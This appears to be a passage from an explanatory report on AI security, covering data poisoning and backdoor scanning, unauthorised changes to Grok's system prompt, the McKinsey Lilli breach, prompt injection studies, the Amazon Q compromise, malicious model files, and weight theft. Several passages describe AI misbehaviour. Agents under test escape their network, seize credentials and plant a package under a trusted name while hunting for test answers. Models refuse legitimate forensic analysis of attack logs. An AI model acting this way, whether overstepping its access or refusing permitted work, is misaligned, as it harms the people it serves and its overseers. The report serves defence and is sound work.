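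Developers can collect the poison from any public protest as easily as its supporters can, and train a filter on it. *LightShed* (Foerster et al., 2025) did this with Nightshade and detected altered pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy. Faulty code is harder to detect, because it may differ from good code by a single character and has no common visual pattern. A strict filter would also throw out useful code. Poison Fountain could still raise the cost of cleaning data, but broad damage to a model trained on carefully filtered data looks unlikely, and nobody has publicly demonstrated any.

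### Catching tampering

Code review, in which a second engineer reads each change before the team adopts it, is the obvious defence against a saboteur in the team, but it might not have helped at ByteDance. The former colleagues say they found the altered code in one machine's installed copy of PyTorch, a standard library for training models, and reviewers normally see only changes to the team's own code. Comparing the checksum of every installed file with that of the official release takes less work and would have exposed the alteration, provided the comparison ran from a machine the suspect couldn't alter. A team can also reinstall the software from a protected master copy before each important run.

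Review is unreliable even when reviewers see the tampered code. *ASMR-Bench* (2026) tested this with nine machine learning research projects and sabotaged versions of them, in which small changes to settings, data or evaluation code led to different results. AI models and people assisted by AI both struggled to identify the sabotaged versions. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, and its first suggested repair was right 42 per cent of the time. This weakness also matters if the saboteur is an AI model. Anthropic's Claude models write research code for their successors, and the company's researchers worry that a model might deliberately insert bugs.

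If a developer records where each piece of data came from, it can remove a bad source and identify the models trained on it. The records don't show which source is bad, and random inspection won't either. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study was trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. Records are more useful for the small, private datasets of post-training, where a developer can require a named person to approve every addition.

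Repeating part of a training run can expose tampering with the machines. The developer returns to a saved checkpoint, trains again on the same data with freshly installed software, and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences. If tampering affected 5 per cent of the intervals between checkpoints, repeating 20 intervals chosen at random would catch it about 64 per cent of the time, assuming that each affected interval showed a clear difference. For a run with 1,000 intervals, this check adds 2 per cent to the computation. It can't detect poisoned data, because the repeat uses the same data.

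Comparing the test scores of successive checkpoints takes fewer resources and shows roughly when a model began to go wrong. This method suits faults like Goku's, once the team suspects that a person rather than a machine caused them. A backdoored model may pass the tests at every checkpoint, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

To find a backdoor, the developer has to search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that does this. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tries those fragments as possible triggers and checks for unusual changes in the model's output and internal activity. It doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, and it recovered working triggers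 from several kinds of backdoored model. It needs access to the weights, so a customer who only rents a model can't use it, and it works best when the backdoor always produces much the same output. A backdoor that inserts a different security hole into code each time would be harder to catch.

Checking the finished model's answers offers some protection if every earlier check has failed. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. The remaining 8 per cent would still reach patients, and few other subjects have such a database.

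## Changing the instructions and data of a deployed system

A developer can lose control of a deployed system even if nobody has tampered with its training, because the system's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, documents and tools. The operator, or anyone who gains the operator's access, can change any of these in minutes without retraining the model.

### One request through the system

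Suppose a furniture maker gives its accounts staff an AI assistant that answers questions and prepares payments. A clerk asks whether an invoice from a supplier, Harlow Timber, is ready to pay. Before sending the question to the model, the company's software adds a system prompt that tells the model to pay suppliers only at the bank account on file and to refer any invoice above £5,000 to a manager. Anyone who can edit the prompt could raise the limit to £50,000, and the change would apply to every clerk's next request.

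The software then searches the company's files for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. Jacky Wright, then technology chief at the consulting firm McKinsey, told The Stack that the firm's internal assistant, Lilli, searches its documents by meaning as well as by keyword. A second program ranks the results again, a filter removes weak ones, and the model writes an answer from the best passages, with citations. At the furniture maker, the search might return the invoice, Harlow's supplier record and a page of the payment policy. An attacker could alter any of these, or could change the labels that the search relies on so that it returns an outdated policy even though every document is intact.

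The model reads the system prompt, the passages and the question, then writes a reply or calls the payment tool. The tool has its own settings, and an attacker who changes them can redirect the money even if the model makes no mistake. After any of these attacks, a checksum of the model file would still match, and the developer's safety tests would still be accurate for the model on its own.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

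The best-known unauthorised prompt changes affected Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

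According to eWeek, Babuschkin added that the employee had been reacting to negative posts on X, that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was not involved. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review, VentureBeat reported. If Babuschkin was right, xAI did review the change but failed to stop a politically contentious instruction that ordinary users soon recognised as a problem.

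The second change was much more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions with remarks about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says this went on for several hours. According to Gizmodo, xAI announced the next evening that somebody had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of xAI's policies.

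In its statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and constant monitoring of Grok's answers.

Outsiders could verify more of the account of the February incident than of the May one. In February, users had read the instruction and the company confirmed it, although the claim that one employee acted alone rests only on xAI's word. In May, xAI did not name anyone or explain how the person had made the change. Grok suddenly kept returning to one subject whatever users asked, which fits a prompt change better than a fault in training. But the prompts that xAI published afterwards couldn't prove which prompt had been running on 14 May.

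Asking a chatbot what instructions it received doesn't establish what they were. In May, Grok described an instruction it had supposedly received, but language models readily produce plausible, made-up explanations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found a similar problem when a user tried to obtain the prompt of a later version. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he first reported that the model appeared to be blocked from revealing it. He then added that the cause might be a display fault, or that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4.

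Another incident, in July 2025, showed the limits of publishing Grok's prompts. An update to a different part of Grok's software restored old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the instructions xAI blamed was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted that this line was missing from xAI's published history of prompts. Because xAI was updating the public copy by hand, he recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service.

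That same month, US lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had introduced (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The company did publish some later changes. Willison (2025) found a new instruction for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

A complete public record of prompts would not reveal bias trained into a model's weights. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that a company with a long-term plan could introduce bias this way, whereas prompts suit impulsive manipulation because they are quick to change. Publishing prompts is still worthwhile because it exposes the easiest method.

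According to xAI, an employee made the February change in a misguided attempt to help the company, which would make it unauthorised but not sabotage. xAI has not said who made the May change or why, so outsiders cannot confidently classify it.

### The test of McKinsey's assistant

An attacker outside the company can also reach a system prompt. In March 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, published an account of how its AI agent had broken into Lilli, an AI system that McKinsey launched in 2023 and that more than 70 per cent of its roughly 43,000 staff used. CodeWall's founder and only employee, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 worth of AI use.

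According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a password and found 22 entry points that didn't require one. A flaw in one of them allowed an outsider to send commands to Lilli's main database that could read and change its contents. CodeWall says the database contained 46.5 million chat messages, and that the agent also found 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches.

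According to CodeWall, the database also held Lilli's system prompts, and an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request. The new prompts could have skewed the advice Lilli gave consultants, removed its restrictions or made it slip confidential information into answers that staff might then send to clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open entry points the next day. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the problem within hours. It said an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to the firm told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". McKinsey didn't mention the prompts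 in its statement or say whether an outsider could have changed them.

The flaw is credible, because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it. But Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a critique on a personal blog, notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the scale it claimed. CodeWall also blurred the difference between data it could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. McKinsey's statement is about what somebody actually accessed, so both companies could be telling the truth.

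Price says McKinsey's team read and amended his post before publication, which makes a serious error about the prompts less likely. But he has a commercial interest in a dramatic story, since CodeWall sells this kind of testing. Other people's summaries are more precise than the evidence allows. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for instance, refers to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall reported 95 configurations, a broader category, and didn't specify how many of them the agent could have changed.

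The break-in exploited a decades-old type of flaw. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that AI mattered more to the damage the break-in could have caused than to how it happened. An altered record in an ordinary database misleads the people who look it up, while an altered system prompt can affect every answer the assistant gives.

### Hidden instructions and false documents

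An attacker may not need to break in. Suppose a fraudster emails the furniture maker a fake Harlow invoice and uses white text on a white background, which the clerk can't see, to tell the assistant that the company has approved a new bank account for Harlow. If this prompt injection works, the assistant prepares a payment to the fraudster, who has used the clerk's authority without logging in.

A poisoned document can do similar damage without containing any instructions. Suppose a resentful employee replaces the bank account number on Harlow's page in the company's internal reference files. The assistant finds the page, repeats the false number and correctly cites its source. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the change. The false page misleads every clerk who asks until somebody corrects it, whereas the fake invoice causes trouble only when the assistant reads it. Poisoned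 training data is harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model.

A poisoned page works only if the search returns it and the model bases its answer on it rather than on any accurate page it also receives. This can take very little false text. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues chose a set of questions and, for each one, added five false passages to a collection of millions of texts. The models then gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers tested older models and knew the questions in advance, but a saboteur in an accounts department can also guess what colleagues will ask.

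Researchers have measured prompt injection more thoroughly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents without the user noticing. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in tasks that included writing code and operating a computer. About 3.2 per cent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

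Even the lowest rate leaves a company at risk if its assistant reads email from strangers. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 messages would have a 63 per cent chance that at least one worked. At 8.5 per cent, 20 messages would give an 83 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

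*IterInject* (2026) shows how much that learning can matter. The researchers tested four models on 248 cases each, using a program that revised its attack after each failure. The first attempts succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, or 1.9 per cent. With revision, the total rose to 635, or 64 per cent. GLM-5.1 was the most resistant model, with 86 successful attacks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least, with 237. These figures aren't comparable with the competition's, which counted every failed attempt separately. An attacker who can't see how the assistant responds would also find it harder to improve the attack.

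Defences also look better when tested against attackers who don't adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and its adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. A company should therefore use filters to reduce the number of successful attacks, but plan for some to get through.

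Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to establish that a prompt injection took place. In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk and a call for assassination, apparently repeating text that users had planted in their profiles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported this explanation in its headline, but the explanation came from Grok's own posts, not from xAI. To confirm it, an investigator would need a record of the text the model received.

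### Controlling changes and limiting the damage

Every change to a system prompt should need a second person's approval and leave a permanent record of who made it. These controls can still fail. In the Grok incidents, reviewers missed the change in February, and old instructions came back through another part of the software in July. A company should record the complete instructions that reach the model, wherever they come from, and compare them automatically with the approved version. It must store this record where the people who edit prompts can't alter it. Kiledjian rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" because that depends on how the company has set up its logging.

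Instructions stored on employees' own computers are easier to overlook. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a package for getting around the restrictions on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Haiou also made lasting changes to the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertised another company's AI service. The advertising was only a nuisance, but the same method could change how an agent writes code. Security software that looks only for malicious programs may miss such changes, because the altered files contain ordinary sentences. Checking only for changes made after installation wouldn't have helped in the Amazon Q compromise, where an attacker got harmful instructions into an official release of the coding assistant.

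Making system prompts read-only would have removed the most serious risk that CodeWall described. An assistant has to read its system prompt to answer a question but never needs to change it. If the database account that handles users' questions can't change prompts, a flaw like Lilli's may still expose them but won't let an intruder alter them. Somebody must still be able to release a new prompt, so this control protects less against an insider with that job. It is also less suitable for documents, because staff need to update supplier records and policies. The furniture maker could instead let only two named employees change bank details, and have the assistant take account numbers only from that record, never from emails or general reference pages.

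Narrow permissions limit what a successful attack can do. Security researcher O'Reilly, speaking to 404 Media about flaws in one popular agent, advised against giving an agent access to everything just because it is convenient. The furniture maker's assistant could be allowed to prepare payments but not send them, and to read supplier records but not edit them. An assistant that reads outside email and confidential files shouldn't also be able to send messages to any address, because an injected instruction could then make it leak the files. These limits don't prevent bad advice, because an assistant can give it without using any tools.

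Payments and deletions are hard or impossible to reverse, so a person should approve them. Approval is useful only if that person checks something the attacker can't control. A manager who reads only the assistant's summary of the fake Harlow invoice will see a convincing reason to pay it, but phoning Harlow on a number already in the company's records will reveal the fraud. Nobody can do this for every payment, and a manager who had to approve 400 invoices a week would soon approve them without checking. If only five of those invoices go to new or changed accounts, checking those five would be practical and would catch both the fake invoice and the altered reference page.

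The remaining control is to restore an earlier version quickly. The company needs saved copies of the prompt, the tool settings and the documents, and must know when each last worked properly. It also has to notice the problem. A program that asked Grok the same few harmless questions every ten minutes would probably have detected the May change almost at once, because the bot was bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. It would not detect a single altered account number unless one of the questions was about Harlow. Restoring all the documents to last week's version would erase a week of legitimate edits, so a separate history for each page is more useful. If the assistant has already sent the money, the company will have to ask the bank to get it back.

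## Attacks through shared software, model repositories and computing services

A company with an AI assistant usually writes only a small part of it. The model, the programs that run it and often the computers come from suppliers that serve thousands of other customers. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with one of these shared parts. The attacker has to defeat the supplier's defences only once, because the customers install the altered version themselves.

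### The Amazon Q compromise

In July 2025 an intruder got instructions for deleting data into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the malicious change to 13 July and reports that the extension had nearly a million installs.

The extension's code is public and anyone can propose a change, but Amazon's staff are supposed to decide which changes to accept. The intruder bypassed this review with an access token, a kind of password that programs use. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, the system that builds the extension had a token with broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used this token to add code directly to the project, and the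 next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code.

Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes the inserted commands as intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. When the extension started, the new code tried to pass these instructions to Amazon Q's command-line program, which can act on the user's machine, so that the assistant would carry out the deletions. This was prompt injection delivered by a software update. It failed because a syntax error in the code stopped the call, according to Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*.

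AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in its services or its customers' systems. A person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Outsiders can't check that claim, but customers escaped harm because the intruder either made a mistake or held back, not because Amazon's review caught the code.

The figure of nearly a million installs covers the extension as a whole. AWS's bulletin doesn't say how many people received version 1.84.0, but the number may have been large, because Visual Studio Code normally updates extensions automatically. In the first version of the bulletin, AWS described an unapproved change that somebody had "attempted" and that had not affected users, so a customer who read only that version could have thought the malicious code had never been released. AWS later revised the bulletin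 to acknowledge that the code had been distributed with the extension and to tell customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0.

A token with narrower permissions would have stopped this attack, and a person who compared each release with the list of approved changes might have caught it. Customers can also wait a week or two before installing an update, in the hope that somebody else will discover any problem first, but this also delays fixes. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in a component that Amazon Q uses in four code editors. An attacker could prepare a project that ran commands once an engineer opened it and agreed to trust it. A customer who put off that update would have stayed vulnerable to a publicly known flaw.

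### Model files that run code

Many developers download models from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets that users upload. A model file should only need to contain numbers and a description of how they fit together, but some formats can also contain commands that run when someone opens the file.

The best-known model file format that can carry malicious code is pickle, Python's built-in method for saving data, which PyTorch users long relied on to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add an instruction that makes Python call almost any function, including one that starts another program. The attacker's commands run when the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model, with the permissions of the person who loaded it. On a researcher's machine, those permissions may be enough to steal passwords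 or erase training data.

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Scanners catch many malicious models but not all. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, described two models whose damaged pickle files Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the harmful ones before it reached the damaged part and stopped with an error.

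Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, removes this risk by leaving out instructions. The file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. A program only has to copy them into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. PyTorch's developers instead limited what a pickle file may do when a user loads it. This protection is weaker because the limits can have flaws. In 2025 the developers disclosed that attackers could get past them in earlier versions of PyTorch.

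A model stored in a safe file format can still be dangerous, because its weights may contain a backdoor and it often comes with separate scripts that the user is told to run. By May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer had discovered a fake copy of a small OpenAI tool on Hugging Face. It came with a script that downloaded a program to steal information from Windows machines. The victims ran this script themselves, so a safe format for the weights would not have protected them.

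### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check where a file came from. The publisher calculates a checksum of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer recalculates the checksum and tests the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who swaps the model on a download site can also replace an unsigned checksum, but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

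A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of the key signed them, but not that the model is safe or that its training data were clean. If an insider plants a backdoor before the developer signs the model, the signature will be valid for the backdoored version. A signature on version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension would also have been valid, because Amazon released it. The user also has to know whose key to expect, since the maker of a fake OpenAI tool can sign it with their own key.

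Attackers can also steal signing keys. Sigstore, a free signing system that several companies have adapted for models, reduces this danger by using keys that expire within minutes and recording every signature in a public log. A developer that monitors the log can spot signatures its staff didn't make. Signing is still worth the small effort because it rules out tampering between the publisher and the user, so investigators have fewer places to look.

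### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The dataset exploited flaws in the way the company automatically processes the datasets that users upload. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws. The agents got out of the closed test network and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

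No person is known to have intended the break-in, so it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of sabotage. But a saboteur with the same access could have done far more damage. The agents first ran commands inside Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI says that in less than 13 hours they went from controlling one processing job to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

Hugging Face published its first account of the intrusion on 16 July and a much longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the longer account. Dubach's personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, follows the company's later corrections.

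| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What investigators found about changes | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and records of search queries | No effect on other customer-facing models or datasets | Schneier |
| Processing servers | 41 workers, on which the agents ran code | New programs and commands left by the agents | OpenAI |
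| Source code | Four private repositories, which the agents downloaded | One draft change, which never went into use | OpenAI |
| Internal database | One database | No changes from the servers examined and no sign of bulk copying | Dubach |
| Credentials | Keys to cloud accounts, the private network, code and staff messaging | Some keys gave permission to make changes | OpenAI and Dubach |

Hugging Face's users mainly needed to know whether the models they downloaded were still genuine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked that its published software was clean. The later accounts agree with this. But Dubach points out that the agents gained permission to make changes, so they may have been able to alter the software even though no altered version went out. Hugging Face's controls blocked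 84 requests to stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one store that held 136 keys.

The agents' own caution also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that every destructive command they sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This is good evidence that the agents weren't trying to destroy anything, but it reveals little about how well Hugging Face could have withstood an attacker who was.

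Other people could have exploited the break-in while it was under way. The agents kept stolen credentials and internal settings in public Hugging Face repositories, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored SC Media article by security researchers who retrieved 510 of the agents' files. One cloud credential worked for several hours after the agents posted it, and a database credential had no expiry date. The researchers don't report that anyone else used the credentials, but this can't be ruled out from either company's account of the agents' actions.

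Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. SANS, a security training organisation, says the early probes were hard to spot because each looked too minor to pass on to a person. It recommends planting fake credentials and servers, since any attempt to use them is a clear sign of an intruder. Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

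The investigators then had to read more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the attack records as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. SANS adds that the records were full of the agents' commentary and test code that resembled real malware, and that the investigators had to separate this material from evidence of genuine damage.

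Hugging Face did all this without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. OpenAI connected the break-in with its agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among their files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials by then, as Willison also notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI stopped the test that day and later restricted access to the weights of the research model mainly responsible.

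OpenAI also found that its agents had attempted a supply-chain attack inside its network. They had put their own software package in an internal store under the name of a trusted one, so any machine requesting the trusted package could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. A signature check would have exposed the swap if the machines required a valid signature and the agents hadn't obtained the signing key.

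### Hijacked model servers and stolen keys

The agents ran much of the attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a password. Hugging Face later made clear that Modal's own systems were not at fault. Criminals also look for machines left unprotected in this way. Machines that run a language model are especially useful to them because they can use the model at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. Attackers can do the same with a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider.

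Symantec, a security software company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to identify the service, use stolen keys or read settings files.

One group mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent. The group told it to look for vulnerable computers, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions described password theft as ordinary software development to keep the model from refusing. The next day, the decoy received a script from another address for installing a cryptocurrency program, apparently on servers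 that manage security cameras.

Symantec's decoy recorded these requests without carrying them out. The findings show what the attackers wanted to do, but not how often a real model obeys such instructions or how many owners have suffered losses. Most of the 127,000 requests were only checks rather than attacks.

Other decoys attracted similar visitors. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* describes one that recorded more than 91,000 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, including a systematic search for exposed language models. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* says that attackers are already using hijacked AI services to run agents against real targets. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the finding, but Symantec independently captured instructions for this kind of agent.

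The security vendor F5 reports that in January 2026 two other security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for operating models on one's own computers. Ollama doesn't normally ask for a password, so anyone who can reach a server can usually use or delete its models. Nobody has established how many of these servers attackers have used.

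The cost to a victim depends on how long the attacker goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent completes all 100,000 steps and the model reads 20,000 tokens at each one. At $2 per million tokens, those 2 billion tokens would cost the owner of a stolen key $4,000. The provider may also suspend the owner's account, because the attacks appear to come from it. If the victim runs the model on their own hardware, the bill is smaller, but their users have to wait while the model processes the attacker's requests.

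Requiring a password and keeping the server off the public internet would prevent most of this. A company can also give each key a spending limit, but a saboteur can then use up the limit and shut down the company's service until somebody raises the limit. An alert at half the limit gives staff a chance to cancel the key first.

### Traffic floods and drone strikes

An attacker can stop a service without breaking into it. ChatGPT had repeated outages on 8 November 2023, which OpenAI attributed to an abnormal pattern of traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack (a flood of junk requests). A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but OpenAI didn't publicly name an attacker at the time. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which makes its claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. The known damage was lost service, since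 a flood of requests doesn't give the sender access to weights or stored conversations.

Language models are easier to overload than ordinary websites because a short question can require a long calculation. If a service can answer 1,000 such questions a second, 10,000 hijacked computers could use all of that capacity by each sending one every ten seconds, and no single computer would look unusually busy. Limits on each account stop this more reliably than limits on each IP address, provided the attacker can't open thousands of accounts. Services that let people ask questions without logging in can't rely on account limits.

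Damage from physical attacks takes longer to repair. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Gulf. They hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged it, according to an AWS status update of 2 March quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. A day earlier, AWS had mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks and a fire. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

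AWS's update confirms that drones damaged its data centres. Press reports, including one in Fortune (2026), attribute the drones to Iran, and there is little reason to doubt them. Iran was firing drones and missiles at Gulf states at the time, in retaliation for the strikes that killed its supreme leader (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). It is less certain that Iran was aiming at all three data centres. Two direct hits in one country are unlikely to be chance, but the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else nearby.

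These data centres served many kinds of customer, and the reported losses were in everyday services, not AI models. But an AI company that kept everything in one of them could have lost both its model and the means to run it. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites so that customers can survive the loss of one, but this helps less when drones hit two sites in the same country. A copy of the weights in another country is better protection. Sending a 2 TB model abroad takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but the company would also need enough specialised chips there to run it, and those are much harder to find at short notice.

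## How model weights are stolen

Unlike deletion and poisoning, which destroy or corrupt a developer's model, theft leaves the original working normally. The harm comes from what somebody else can do with the copy.

### What a thief gains and what they still need

Someone who runs a stolen model on their own machines pays for chips and electricity but doesn't pay the developer, who can't monitor or limit their use. Open-weight models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download, give a good idea of what a thief could do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts them with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic caught people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. It couldn't ban someone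 running a stolen copy, because that person wouldn't be using an account.

A thief can also remove the safeguards. The filters that check questions and answers are usually separate programs, so they don't come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. So can "abliteration", a method that suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

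The weights also let a thief look for weaknesses in private. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot has to send it prompts, and the provider may notice and close the account. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt would alter the answer, then try only the best prompts on the official service. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University did this with open-weight models and found strings of text that also got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots, though they worked much better on some than on others. A thief would have the added advantage of being able to study the target model itself.

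Running the model takes specialised hardware. Even with its weights rounded to fit in half a terabyte, a trillion-weight model needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice eight or more, because running it takes memory beyond what the weights occupy. At $2 an hour per chip, renting eight would cost $16 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that, but serving millions of customers would take many thousands of chips.

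The thief also needs software to run the model. Free programs for running language models are widely available, but if the stolen model has an unusual architecture, someone must write the code that these programs lack. A rival laboratory could probably do this, but a lone criminal might not be able to. The weights also don't include the search systems and tools that the developer's product uses.

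A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer releases better ones. The thief can train it further, but without the developer's data and experiment records. The stolen model's value also depends on which models people can download legally. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at certain tasks. If that is right, year-old weights may be worth little to a thief who only wants a capable model.

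### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, which it calls attack vectors, and divides them into nine categories.

| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a fix the company hasn't installed; reported flaws without a full fix; a single flaw unknown to the software's maker; a large supply of such flaws | Staff put off an update, and an intruder takes over the server |
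| Compromising existing credentials | Deceiving staff; guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed passwords; widening access already gained | A caller posing as IT support talks an engineer into revealing a login code |
| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or login checks; deliberate backdoors; coding errors; possession of the system's secret keys | An intruder with the login system's secret key creates a valid pass for any employee |
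| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in | A researcher leaves a copy of the weights in a folder that the whole company can open |
| AI-specific attacks | Existing flaws in machine learning software; deliberate tampering with that software; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation | A model file downloaded for a test runs hidden commands |
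| Difficult access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no internet connection; reading signals that equipment gives off; eavesdropping and wiretaps | An infected USB drive carries data out of an isolated network |
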